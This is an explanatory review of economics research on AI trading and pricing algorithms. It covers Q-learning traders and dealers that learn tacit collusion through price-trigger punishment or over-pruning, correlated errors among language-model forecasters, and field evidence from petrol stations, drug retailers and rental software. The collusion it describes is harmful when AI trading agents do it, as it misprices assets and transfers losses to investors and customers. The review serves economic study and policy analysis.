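A single informed trader reveals 50% of the variance, two reveal 67%, and ten reveal 91%. If the ten act as one, each places a tenth of the single trader's order, and the share revealed falls back to 50%. They have a strong motive to do this, because together they would earn about 74% more than by competing, all of it at the expense of noise traders.

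The amount of noise trading does not affect how much noise remains in the price. When noise traders place larger orders, the market maker moves the price less for each share ordered, so informed traders can place larger orders too, which offsets the added noise. Informed traders therefore always leave a fair amount of noise in the price.

These benchmark figures assume that everyone understands the market perfectly and that all informed traders have the same information. Experiments with learning traders use a modified model, so the 91% and 50% are not results from those experiments.

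### Traders that learn to hold back

In the working paper *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced the informed traders in such a model with Q-learning algorithms. They were revising the paper for the *American Economic Review* in July 2025.

In each period of the simulation, traders exchange a new asset that pays off at the end of the period, much like an option about to expire. Two algorithms know the payoff exactly and decide how much to buy or sell. They also remember the previous period's payoff and price. Each chooses from 15 order sizes, which range from slightly less than a perfect cartel would trade to slightly more than competing traders would.

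The researchers made two changes to the rest of Kyle's market. They added investors who ignore news and buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above. These could be amateurs who follow price charts or pension funds that buy more protection when it is cheap. They also gave the market maker a second aim, to avoid holding a large inventory as well as to price accurately. When there are many investors who ignore news, the price depends mainly on how many shares they will absorb. When there are few, the market maker concentrates on what it can infer from the orders, as in Kyle's model.

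Dou and colleagues simulated 1,000 markets for each setting, running each one until no algorithm's strategy had changed for a million periods. They used the same profit measure as Calvano and colleagues, where 0 means competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. The measure averaged about 0.75 when there was little noise and many investors did not respond to news.

The gain in money was smaller than that suggests. The algorithms earned about 10% more than competing traders would have, and a perfect cartel of two could have earned only about 13% more than competitors. The difference is small because two competitors already trade cautiously. On average they move the price two-thirds of the way to the payoff, while a cartel moves it halfway. If price impact stays constant and both algorithms hold back equally, a profit measure of 0.75 means the price moves about 58% of the way, so mispricing grows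 from about 33% of the news to about 42%.

Dou and colleagues found that the algorithms sustained these profits with a price-trigger strategy. Each places small orders as long as the previous price moved only moderately in response to the payoff. If the price moved a lot, both switch to large orders for a while, which reduces everyone's profits. An algorithm can't see the other's orders, so the price is its only evidence that the other has stopped placing small ones.

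Several tests support this explanation. In one, the researchers added an unexpected noise order that moved the price in the same direction as a larger order from a rival would. When this order was about 0.25% of the algorithms' usual order size, they did not react. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both traded more aggressively in the next period, and by similar amounts at all three sizes, which is what a trigger would produce. In another test, the researchers forced one algorithm to place a larger order for one period. It earned more and the other lost, but in the following period both traded aggressively and both lost. In a third test, the researchers removed the previous price from the information the algorithms could use, and the profit measure fell to zero.

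The algorithms learn to hold back without reasoning about each other. At first both place orders at random, and large orders look best. As they explore less, both always place large orders, which lowers profits and the estimated value of large orders. Through occasional random choices, they then learn that small orders do better after a period in which the price moved only moderately. Once both place small orders after such a period, the next price also moves only moderately, so the pattern repeats and the estimated value of small orders rises. After a big price movement, large orders still have the highest estimated value, so the algorithms place them, which punishes a trader that stops holding back.

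Price-trigger collusion limits itself because it works only while prices are informative. In a noisy market, a large price movement may have nothing to do with the other algorithm, so an algorithm would often punish innocent behaviour and miss real deviations. Dou and colleagues prove that the strategy cannot work when noise is large. It also fails when there are few news-blind investors, because informed traders then leave too much noise in the price, much as they do in Kyle's model. The more the traders hold back, the less of each price movement comes from their orders, and the harder it becomes to tell whether one of them has stopped holding back.

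### Traders that give up on large orders

In the simulations, noise restored competition only partly. The profit measure fell as noise increased from a low level, but it rose again at high levels and never reached zero.

The cause in noisy markets is a learning error that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. Suppose a large order earns $10 on average and a small order $8, but the large order's results vary much more because it is more exposed to noise traders. If a few lucky trades raise the estimate for the large order to $15, the algorithm keeps placing large orders, and later results bring the estimate back towards $10. If a few unlucky trades lower it to $5, the algorithm switches to small orders. Because exploration has nearly ended, it rarely places a large order again, and the estimate stays too low. The algorithm therefore corrects its overestimates but rarely its underestimates,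 and this bias is strongest for the actions with the most variable results.

The algorithm ends up behaving as if it disliked risk, though nobody programmed it to. When both algorithms make the same mistake, both earn more, because neither moves the price as far as it would if they were competing.

The researchers repeated their test in a noisy market by forcing one algorithm to place a larger order for one period. Again it earned more and the other lost, but this time the other did not react. The first went back to small orders in the next period, so neither was punishing the other. The same pattern appeared in markets with few news-blind investors, whatever the level of noise.

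Over-pruning does not depend on detecting anything, so it lacks the limit on price-trigger collusion. In the simulations, it grew stronger as noise increased. Making prices harder to read would disrupt traders that watch one another through prices, but could make over-pruning worse. Dou and colleagues similarly warn that restricting trading algorithms' memory may prevent price-trigger collusion, but may also cause the algorithms to discard more of the aggressive strategies that make prices accurate.

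Over-pruning can be corrected from outside in a way that price-trigger collusion cannot, because the larger order was profitable and nobody punished it. A trader who estimated its profits better could place such orders in every period, and the price would move closer to the asset's value. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would soon discard pricing algorithms that grossly fail to optimise, and the same ought to apply to trading algorithms. But the firm would first have to notice the missing profit, and the noise that misled the algorithm also makes that profit hard to see in the firm's accounts.

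### What happens to prices

Under both mechanisms, more collusion came with lower liquidity, less informative prices and more mispricing. Liquidity was low when an extra order from a noise trader left the market maker holding a lot of unwanted inventory. Mispricing was the average gap between the price and the payoff after random noise cancelled out.

Dou and colleagues measured informativeness as the ratio, r, of the variance of the informed traders' orders to the variance of the noise traders' orders. The price removes roughly r/(1 + r) of the uncertainty about the payoff, or 50% when r is 1 and 91% when r is 10, in line with Kyle's benchmark.

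The conversion shows that the two-trader experiments lost little information where news-blind investors were numerous. In the low-noise markets, the informed orders were so much larger than the noise that the price was almost perfectly informative with or without collusion. Anyone who knew that the price moved only 58% of the way could have worked out the payoff from the price. In the noisy markets, the experiment's parameters imply a loss of only about three percentage points. The main harm in these experiments was therefore mispricing, which affects anyone who takes the price at face value. Kyle's benchmark suggests that much more information could be lost if many traders held back together.

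It is doubtful that many traders would act as one. When Dou and colleagues increased the number of informed algorithms from two to nine, the profit measure fell throughout in noisy markets and from four traders onwards in low-noise markets. Informativeness and liquidity improved relative to a perfect cartel, and mispricing declined. The simulations therefore suggest that the benchmark's worst outcome, in which ten traders act exactly as one, is also the least likely. Adding traders helped under both mechanisms, which supports the optimistic view, although the experiment only went up to nine.

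Making the algorithms more patient, by raising the discount factor from 0.05 to 0.95, increased collusion in low-noise markets, where the threat of punishment sustains it. It had little effect in noisy markets, as one would expect if collusion there results from a mistake about current profits.

The losses also fell on different people. In the low-noise market, each algorithm earned about 54 per period on average, and the news-blind investors lost the combined 108. With high noise, the algorithms earned the same amount, but 20 of the 108 came from noise traders. The market maker roughly broke even in both cases, so no one could have detected the problem from its profits.

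Learning took even longer than in Calvano's experiment, between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one trade per second around the clock, that is about eight months to 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train trading algorithms in simulated markets before using them with real money. Yang, in a discussion of *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asked whether traders train for that long, whether they have enough data, and whether market conditions stay the same from one period to the next. A fund can simulate as many trades as it likes, but the value of that training depends on how accurately the simulation models the other traders.

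### Dealers that stop undercutting

Market makers compete more like shops, by offering slightly better quotes than other dealers. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) studied what happens when Q-learning algorithms set those quotes in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*.

In their simulations, a client who wants to buy one share asks two dealers for a price. The dealers don't know what the share will pay. The client buys at the lower price if it is below what the share is worth to her, which is its payoff plus an amount that reflects her personal reasons for wanting it, such as a need to hedge. The share then pays off, the dealers record their profits, and a new client arrives with a new share. Each simulation repeats this a million times.

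Dealers in this market face adverse selection, meaning that clients are more likely to buy when the share is worth more. Suppose a share pays either $90 or $110 with equal probability, but three-quarters of purchases happen when it pays $110. The share is worth $100 on average, but $105 on average when a client buys it. A dealer who charges $100 loses an average of $5 per sale, so the competitive quote is $105. Economists call this the Glosten–Milgrom price, after the model that introduced it.

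The algorithms learned to charge more when there was adverse selection, although they had no model of it. But their quotes settled well above the competitive level. Punishment for undercutting cannot explain this, because Colliard and colleagues designed the experiment so that the algorithms could not respond to each other's past quotes.

Their explanation is that dealers have trouble discovering that undercutting is profitable. If both dealers in the example charge $115, they split a $10 margin and make an average of $5 each per client. A dealer who drops to $114 wins every sale and makes $9, which is $4 more. If both charge $108, dropping to $107 raises a dealer's average profit from $1.50 to $2, a gain of only 50 cents. These figures ignore the extra sales that lower prices bring. But each sale at $107 either earns $17 or loses $3, depending on what the share pays, and the dealer earns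 nothing if the client walks away. As quotes fall, the gain from undercutting shrinks, but profits still vary widely by chance. An algorithm therefore needs more and more trials to detect the gain, while exploring less and less. Eventually the dealers stop undercutting, and the quote stops falling.

Adverse selection raises quotes but reduces the markup over the competitive price. It makes dealers' profits at a given quote vary less, so the benefit of undercutting is easier to detect. The markup was larger when clients had very different personal reasons to trade, because profits then varied more. In these simulations, a market where clients had no informational advantage was less competitive, although it might seem the safest place to leave quotes to learning software.

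More dealers brought quotes closer to the competitive price, whereas in standard theory two are enough to reach it. Smaller price steps make it cheaper to undercut, but they also give the algorithm more prices to try, so it tries each one less often. When the steps became small enough, quotes became less competitive.

The quotes also adjusted unevenly to changes in the market. After training, Colliard and colleagues changed how much the share's payoff varied, which changes the cost of adverse selection. When the cost rose, the dealers earned less at their usual quote, its estimated profit fell below that of a higher quote, and they soon raised their prices. When the cost fell, they earned more at their usual quote. This should have prompted one dealer to undercut the other, but it raised the usual quote's estimated profit, so both kept a price that had become too high.

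The dealers' quotes also responded imperfectly to information. In a version where two clients arrive before the share pays off, a purchase by the first suggests that the share is valuable, and a refusal suggests that it isn't. The dealers raised their quotes too much after a purchase and lowered them too little after a refusal, so the second client faced an even less competitive price than the first. The dealers had less experience here, because each could learn how to respond to a purchase only from the cases where the first client bought.

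The high quotes result from poor learning, but firms have little reason to improve it by making their algorithms explore for longer. When Colliard and colleagues let the dealers choose their own settings, neither wanted more exploration, which means trying more quotes that lose money. Exploring more does help a dealer undercut its rival profitably for a while, but eventually the other algorithm lowers its quotes too, and both firms end up worse off. Colliard concludes in *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive* that investors could end up paying more because of automation.

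### Whether this is collusion

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to Dou and colleagues' use of the word "collusion". He writes that colluding means having a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing, yet Dou and colleagues say in their abstract that there is no agreement, communication or intent. He thinks they have given a sinister name to ordinary market behaviour.

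The objection to the word "collusion" has merit. The single informed trader in Kyle's model also holds back to protect her profits, and she has nobody to collude with. Even ten informed traders competing fiercely keep some of what they know out of the price. Economists also define collusion differently. Calvano and colleagues require a scheme of rewards and punishments. Dou and colleagues accept that over-pruning may not meet that definition, and they use a broader one that covers any outcome where traders earn more than competitors would and each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense.

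But the objection doesn't affect what happens to the price. Dou and colleagues measure how much further the algorithms hold back than competing traders would, so they do not count all caution as collusion. In Kyle's benchmark, if ten informed traders each place a tenth of a monopolist's order, the price removes 50% of the uncertainty about value, instead of the 91% it removes when they compete. This is true whether the traders agreed to place small orders or each separately gave up on large ones after a run of bad luck.

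Whether to call this collusion matters more in court. Dou and colleagues point out that antitrust enforcement looks for communication or evidence of shared intent, and these algorithms produce neither. If Brown is right that collusion requires agreement, current law hardly covers prices that are wrong for this reason.

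## The case that shared models and data give traders the same errors

Dou and colleagues' trading algorithms had exact information about what an asset would pay and traded in a way that kept part of it out of the price. Prices can also be wrong when traders compete fully, if they all misjudge the asset in the same way and so have no reason to trade against its price. AI agents could make such shared errors because they run on similar models, or because they analyse the same public data more thoroughly than people did.

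### What averaging removes

A price can be more accurate than nearly all the traders behind it, because some overestimate an asset's value while others underestimate it, and many of these mistakes cancel out. Suppose that N traders value a share, that they are right on average, and that each has a typical error of σ, measured by the standard deviation. If the price is the average of their valuations, the variance of its error is

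σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

where ρ is the correlation between any two traders' errors. (The average of N errors combines N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by N².) The term with N in it comes from mistakes peculiar to individual traders, and it shrinks as more of them take part. The other term is the correlated error, the part of their mistakes that traders have in common, and extra traders do nothing to reduce it.

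With 100 traders and a σ of $10, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the price | Typical disagreement between traders | Equivalent number of independent traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0 | $10.0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | $7.1 | $7.1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | $9.5 | $3.2 | 1.1 |

Disagreement, measured as the typical distance between one trader's valuation and the average, is σ√(1 − ρ). It falls as the price becomes less accurate, so traders agree most closely when the price is furthest off. At a correlation of 0.9, an observer who took the errors to be independent would divide the disagreement of $3.20 by the square root of 100, the number of traders, and expect the price to be within about 32 cents of the share's value, but the typical error is 30 times that.

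Even a correlation of 0.1 between traders' errors raises the typical price error to $3.3, more than three times what it would be if the errors were independent.

### Why competition might favour a single model

Jonathan Hall, then an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, explained in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) how competition could push traders towards the same model. He offered the argument as a thought experiment about technology he did not yet see in markets. Gensler and Bailey had already warned in 2020 that uniform deep-learning models might increase herding, according to *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026).

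Hall imagines a neural network called Val that has learned from all past prices and all readable data about companies and economies. During a long calm period Val outperforms human traders, so investors move their money to it and the humans leave the market. Hall saw this in his own career. Traders once raced to react to American employment figures, but now no sensible person tries to beat the machines at it. Once firms agree on the best way to build such a model, and it can process all the data, nobody has a financial reason to fund a different one.

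The process is hard to resist because prices become more accurate along the way. But Hall thinks markets owe some of their diversity to human limitations. People can't read everything, so they read different things and make different mistakes. Replacing them with a single well-informed model removes that diversity. He compares the result to the 1990s, when banks and funds copied the quantitative methods of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which nearly collapsed in 1998.

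Hall calls this an intuition and says AI may well increase diversity at first. Models trained on different data or for different time horizons might also keep responding differently.

The weakest step is the claim that nobody would fund alternatives. Suppose the price equals the shared model's valuation, and a newcomer whose valuations are no more accurate trades in proportion to the gap between her valuation and the price. Her average profit is proportional to σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is now the correlation between her errors and the price's. She therefore makes money on average as long as her errors are not perfectly correlated with the price's. An independent trader earns more when the shared error is larger, as the optimists would expect.

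By the same expression, a newcomer who buys her model from a different company earns only a tenth of what an independent trader would if the model's errors have a correlation of 0.9 with everyone else's. That may not cover her costs, in which case this correction would fail. She also has to wait until the asset's value becomes known. The shared error may never show during Hall's calm period, and clients may leave her for the reasons that Shleifer and Vishny gave. The strength of the monoculture argument therefore depends heavily on how similar the available models' errors are.

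### How similar the models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. Some wrong answers are tempting to people too, so the comparison with random picks probably exaggerates how unusual the models are. The questions were also not about trading.

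Forecasting is closer to what a trader does. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters, a range from older research.

Much of that 0.77 correlation may come from chance in the outcomes, because Spiro measures each forecast against what happened. Three forecasters with perfect judgement would always agree, so their errors would have a correlation of 1. But the models also had some ignorance in common. The human forecasters' combined prediction had about half the average squared error of the best model, so people knew things that all three models missed.

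Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave 3,000 Polymarket questions to six Claude and Qwen models. The correlation between the models' squared errors was 0.42 on questions settled by the end of 2024 and 0.62 on those settled after June 2025, whose answers the models were less likely to remember. The increase was mostly among the Claude models. The later figure is more relevant to trading, which involves predicting the future, but it also reflects luck, and only 14 of the roughly 1,500 later questions were about finance.

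Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, avoided the problem of luck by comparing trading decisions, which don't depend on how events turn out. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios that varied in price trend, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between price and value. They then removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap and compared the rest. Its variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over more models could not bring it below 0.010. In the averaging formula, this is a correlation of about 0.5, the middle row of the table. More capable models behaved more alike, and it made no significant difference whether the same company had built them. Buying models from several suppliers might therefore do little to reduce the correlation.

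The measurement by Ross and colleagues is the most relevant of these, but not all the behaviour they compared is error, since following a trend can be sensible. They also averaged five answers per scenario before comparing models, which removes some of the randomness that would make individual agents differ.

Models from different companies also seem to predict gains in share prices too often. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, Claude-Fable-5 and GPT-5.6 predicted gains in 69–70% of cases, but only 51% of the returns were positive. The averaging formula assumes that traders are right on average, so this shared bias adds to the errors in the table. It is easier to correct than other shared errors, though, because anyone who knows about it can subtract it.

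The three models' typical forecasts were also less than half as large as the actual price movements. *LEAF* (2026) similarly found that commercial models favoured moderate or neutral forecasts for medium-sized companies whose shares mostly moved a lot. Such small forecasts are weaker evidence of a shared mistake, because most price movements are unpredictable and a good forecaster should predict smaller ones than actually occur.

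Other results suggest that the models are not interchangeable. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) gave models analysts' consensus forecast to test whether a common starting point would make their earnings forecasts more alike. The range of the models' average positions among human analysts instead widened from the 37th–49th percentile to the 30th–75th, and their forecasts of actual earnings became less accurate.

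*TimeSeek* (2026) compared the errors of ten models with those of prediction-market prices and found correlations of only 0.19–0.41. Although the studies measure errors differently, language models seem to share more errors with one another than with today's markets. That would fit Hall's guess about timing, since the first AI traders would bring a new perspective to a market of people and later ones would mostly repeat it.

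Counting the models in use can also overstate their diversity, because only agents that trade affect the price. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with equal numbers of agents from three families of small, freely available models. When they added explanatory wording to an announcement of layoffs, the share of orders from Mistral agents rose from 17.5% to 57.4%. In a simple model of the market, each family's errors affect the price in proportion to the number of its agents that trade. A company's press office could therefore unknowingly influence which family's errors affect the price most.

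Li and Bandyopadhyay cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language-model agents herded less than human professionals had. But agents that don't copy one another can still make the same mistake if they interpret the same report in the same way.

### How better analysis can crowd out new facts

*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026), a preprint, describes a loss of information that doesn't depend on traders using the same model. Suppose one investor visits a supplier and learns that a company's orders are unexpectedly strong, while another uses AI to find a pattern in published reports. Both may make money, but only the first has found private information, a fact that isn't in the public record. If the first investor also uses the AI, it predicts the company's sales from public reports so well that the supplier's clue changes her forecast less, and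 she trades less on it. Her forecast improves, but the price reflects less of what she learned from the supplier.

In the simplest case, the weight that a good forecaster puts on a private clue is

P / (P + ν)

where P is the variance that remains after she has analysed the public record, and ν is the variance of the clue's error. In one of Shimao's examples, the variance is 1 before any analysis and ν is 0.49. The clue gets a weight of 0.67 if the public record contains nothing useful, 0.52 if it contains two useful observations, and 0.24 if it contains twelve.

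The averaging formula shows what this could do to a crowd. If all traders extract the same information from the public record and each adds an independent clue, the correlation between their errors works out at one minus the weight on the clue. As the useful public observations increase from none to twelve, the correlation rises from 0.33 to 0.76. Each trader's typical error falls by 40%, but the error of their average valuation falls by only 9%. With two public observations, the average is slightly worse than with none. (In Shimao's own market, traders also learn from the price, so these figures are only an illustration.)

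Prices in such a market can still become more useful to some people. Shimao separates what the price tells an observer with limited tools into two parts:

I(θ; p | F) = I(θ; p | U) + [I(θ; U | F) − I(θ; U | F, p)]

Here θ is the economic condition that everyone wants to know, such as demand for a company's products, and p is the price. F is what the limited observer can extract from the public record, and U is what an advanced observer can extract from it. I(θ; p | F) measures how much seeing the price reduces uncertainty about θ for someone who already has F.

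The first term on the right is new information, which the price reveals even to someone who has done the best available public analysis. The term in brackets is shared analysis, the part of the advanced analysis that the limited observer learns from the price. It equals what she would learn from the advanced analysis before seeing the price, minus what she would still learn from it afterwards.

The two parts can move in opposite directions. In Shimao's numerical market, the spread of advanced AI reduces the new information in the price by about 13% but raises the total that the limited observer learns from it by about 36%. An amateur investor could be better off. But a company manager whose analysts have already studied the public record would learn less from the share price, and she is the one who needs it to contain facts she doesn't have.

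### How retraining adds to the loss

Shimao also measures new information by its precision, which is the inverse of the variance of the noise around it. After subtracting everything that can be inferred from public data, an observer is left with a signal that combines traders' private clues and unrelated orders. Its precision is

A² / (variance of unrelated orders)

where A is how strongly all traders together respond to what their clues reveal. In the main example, investors who make up 55% of the market upgrade from software that uses only the latest economic releases to software that also uses three earlier rounds of releases, prices and payouts. Precision falls from 2.47 to 2.26 as soon as they start trading with it.

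In this first step, the upgraded investors put 37% less weight on their clues. But they are also surer of their forecasts, which have about 20% less variance, and this encourages them to take larger positions. On balance, their trades respond about 21% less to their clues. Shimao proves that, under the model's assumptions about forecasting, this response falls whenever the clues concern the same thing that drives the asset's payoff.

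Precision falls further, to 2.07, once all investors have retrained their software on the changed market. For those who never upgraded, the price is now a better guide than before, because it contains analysis they couldn't do themselves. They rely on it more and on their own clues less, so their trades may add less of what they know to the price. In one of Shimao's examples, these investors account for much of the additional loss of precision.

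In total, precision falls by about 16%, a noticeable but modest amount. If public analysis left a variance of 1, the price would remove about 67% of it instead of 71%.

Shimao found the same pattern in simulated markets where neural networks learned to trade. As adoption widened, seeing the price became 12.4% more valuable for a limited observer's forecasts and 6.8% less valuable for an advanced observer's. The benefit of upgrading to a better algorithm fell by 44%, since the price already contained much of the information the upgrade would provide. Grossman and Stiglitz described how informative prices reduce the reward for research in the same way.

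The model takes the supply of private clues as given, so it leaves out AI's effect on that supply, which may be the most important effect. AI might make it cheaper to find new facts, for instance by counting lorries in satellite images, and the new information could outweigh the loss. But traders who hardly use their clues may stop paying for them, and prices would then lose more information than Shimao calculates.

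### Tests with earnings and language models

Shimao's first test outside simulations uses 58,807 quarterly observations of American companies from 2018 to 2025. Two statistical models predicted how far each company's next earnings would differ from analysts' forecasts. The simpler model used 14 facts about a company's accounts and past share performance, while the richer one used 54 and could detect more complicated patterns. Shimao then added the company's current share price, market value and latest monthly return to both models. This reduced the simpler model's squared error by 0.60% and the richer model's by 0.14%.

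The comparison supports the idea that people can get the benefit of analysis from prices without doing it themselves. The difference between the two models was positive in seven of the eight years and remained when Shimao used more recent accounts. But both improvements are tiny. More importantly, the test has no data on traders' private clues or their use of AI, so it can't show whether AI makes prices reveal fewer new facts.

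The second test measured how language models use a private clue. Shimao gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol anonymous accounts from 50 cases, each covering one company in one quarter. The prompts included a fictional research note that predicted earnings either well above or well below analysts' forecasts. When the note's estimate rose by one unit, GPT-5.2 raised its forecast by 0.705 on average and GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.684. When the prompts also included a history of the company's share returns, the figures were 0.749 and 0.707. With the history, the newer model responded about 6% less to the note than GPT-5.2 did, and the gap between the models was nearly double the gap without it.

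A newer model that gets more out of public data should behave roughly like this. The theory also suggests that useful public data should make any forecaster rely less on the note, but both models relied on it more when they had the history. Shimao also found that the returns did not improve earnings predictions in these 50 cases. In an earlier set of 20 cases, most of the difference between the models persisted when Shimao substituted another company's returns. As Shimao acknowledges, the models may therefore differ for reasons largely unrelated to how much they learned from public data.

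So far, the evidence for this second route is mainly one researcher's theoretical model and simulations, and the real-world tests are indirect. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect in an actual market is unknown.

### Currency algorithms that traded alike

Earlier trading algorithms also behaved alike, apparently without doing much harm. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2014) studied records from an electronic currency market that showed which orders came from computers. Computers traded with one another less than random matching would predict. This suggests that their strategies were highly correlated, because computers that all want to buy dollars at the same moment can't buy them from each other. Yet the study found no clear sign that this correlation made exchange rates more volatile or less efficient, and on two measures algorithmic trading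 made prices more efficient.

One of those measures was how often traders could profit from inconsistent exchange rates. If a euro costs $1.20 and a dollar costs 100 yen, a euro should cost 120 yen. When it costs only 119, every well-designed algorithm buys euros with yen. Their trades are highly correlated, but they share no error, because the trade is correct by simple arithmetic. The more algorithms make it, the sooner the inconsistency disappears.

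The averaging formula concerns correlated errors, so correlated trades alone are not evidence of a problem. In a simulation by Ross and colleagues, language-model agents received a roughly accurate estimate of an asset's value, and replacing noise traders with more of them brought the price closer to that value. In another version, every agent also read eight comments in each round claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. With only language-model agents in the market, the average pricing error was then five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. No one in the simulation had another source of information, so it shows how bad a shared error can become when nobody can correct it, but gives little evidence of how often that would happen.

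To do harm that the currency algorithms did not, AI agents would have to make correlated judgements about value, and their mistakes would have to last. Arithmetic cannot settle questions of value, such as what a share is worth, which an agent might decide by reading company reports. A wrong view of a company's prospects can survive for years before the company's earnings show that it was wrong, whereas an inconsistency between exchange rates disappears within seconds.

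Finally, the agents would need to control so much of the money in a market that people with other views could not move the price back. The currency algorithms still traded with many humans. The Bank of England found that firms made little use of advanced AI in core trading, which suggests that this condition does not yet hold in most markets. It could hold sooner in small markets, such as those for shares in small companies or obscure prediction contracts, where a few thousand similar agents might outnumber everyone else.

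## Does algorithmic collusion occur outside simulations?

Calvano and colleagues' simulated sellers needed about 850,000 rounds of practice before their prices settled at a high level. A real shop would have to charge many random prices while learning and lose money on most of them, so economists disagree about whether such collusion could arise in a real market.

### Objections to the Q-learning results

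Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined closely how the algorithm works in *Artificial Collusion* (2022) and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Long and costly training is one barrier to its use. Another is that a competitor could easily exploit it, as Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer note in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024).

Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin raised a different doubt in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023). They simulated algorithms that buy, store and resell electricity, and argued that the seemingly collusive outcomes could come from too little exploration rather than clever strategy. As with the trading algorithms, a better competitor could correct a price caused by poor exploration, but not one that rivals defend by punishing price cuts. Calvano and colleagues found good evidence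 of such punishment in their own simulated market by forcing an algorithm to cut its price.

The outcome also depends on what the algorithm learns from each sale. A basic Q-learner that charges $12 updates only its estimate of what $12 earns. If it also knows what its rival charged and how customers choose, it can work out what $11 would have earned and update that estimate too. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes compared such designs in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (2024). Algorithms that learned only from the prices they had charged ended up with high prices, while those that also learned from prices they had not charged ended up near competitive levels. A firm with a decent model of its customers might well choose the second design.

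Defenders of the Q-learning results can point to similar findings in richer settings. Timo Klein (2021) found high prices when sellers took turns setting prices, and Calvano and colleagues (2021) found them when sellers could monitor one another only imperfectly. Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai (2021) found them with another type of learning algorithm.

A comparison of learning methods gives the sceptics more support. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard methods with one another and with themselves, in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings that did not involve a method called UCB had reached competitive prices, while two UCB sellers stayed near the highest price allowed. Because even a tiny price cut wins the whole market in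 this setting, the results may understate the risk for shops whose products differ. Still, they suggest that high prices come from particular methods in particular markets, not from learning software in general. The methods used in commercial pricing software are mostly trade secrets, so the evidence has to come from prices that real customers paid.

### Petrol stations, allergy drugs and rents

German petrol stations must report each price change to the authorities, which gives researchers an unusually complete record of prices. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied what followed in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024).

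No public list showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from how stations set prices. They looked for abrupt shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They classified a station as an adopter if several of these measures shifted at about the same time.

In the 2020 working paper, margins rose by 9% on average at adopting stations with local competitors and did not rise at those without. Among pairs of stations that competed only with each other, margins did not change when only one adopted but rose by 28% when both did. That increase began only about a year after both had adopted.

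This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped each station understand its customers better, because local monopolists and lone adopters should then have gained as well. The delay is also consistent with algorithms gradually learning not to undercut. One rival without the software was apparently enough to keep margins down, much as an independent error signal would.

The study's weak point is that the researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software from breaks in their pricing. A station with a new manager or head-office policy might also start to change prices more often, and some adopters may have shown no clear break. Stations that buy the software may also differ from those that don't. To address this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand was adopting, which should have little to do with conditions on its street. That helps,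 unless the brand changed something else at the same time. The researchers could not observe what the software had learned. They found higher margins where both rivals probably used algorithms, and inferred that the algorithms had stopped competing.

To study pricing speed in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy drugs at five large American online retailers. Some could change prices every hour, one changed them daily, and the others only weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest ones, and the weekly retailers about 30% more.

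Their explanation requires no punishment and hardly any learning. Suppose two shops have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price) units. If they set prices at the same moment, each charges $4 and earns $32. Now suppose one shop can reprice after it sees the other's price. The slow shop knows that the fast one will answer a price cut by lowering its own price, so a cut wins fewer customers than it would if the fast shop's price stayed fixed. The slow shop does best to charge about $4.29, and the fast shop then charges $4.07. Both shops earn more than before, with $33.15 for the fast one and $32.14 for the slow one.

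Brown and MacKay estimated that this kind of competition raised average prices by about 5% in their market. They could observe how often each retailer changed its prices, which is better evidence than an inferred adoption date. However, the 5% comes from a model of how the retailers would have priced with equal technology, and retailers that reprice weekly may differ from the others in ways unrelated to software. The case also shows that automation can raise prices without collusion in Calvano's sense. A seller that can undercut within the hour discourages slower sellers from cutting their prices, even though the same speed would let it correct high prices quickly.

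Competing landlords often buy their pricing software from the same company. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim collected data by hand on which American property managers had adopted such software and matched it to rents between 2005 and 2019. A model in which users of the same software maximise their joint profit explained the rents better than one in which each landlord maximises its own profit. Under that model, coordination added about $25 a month to the average rent in the affected buildings.

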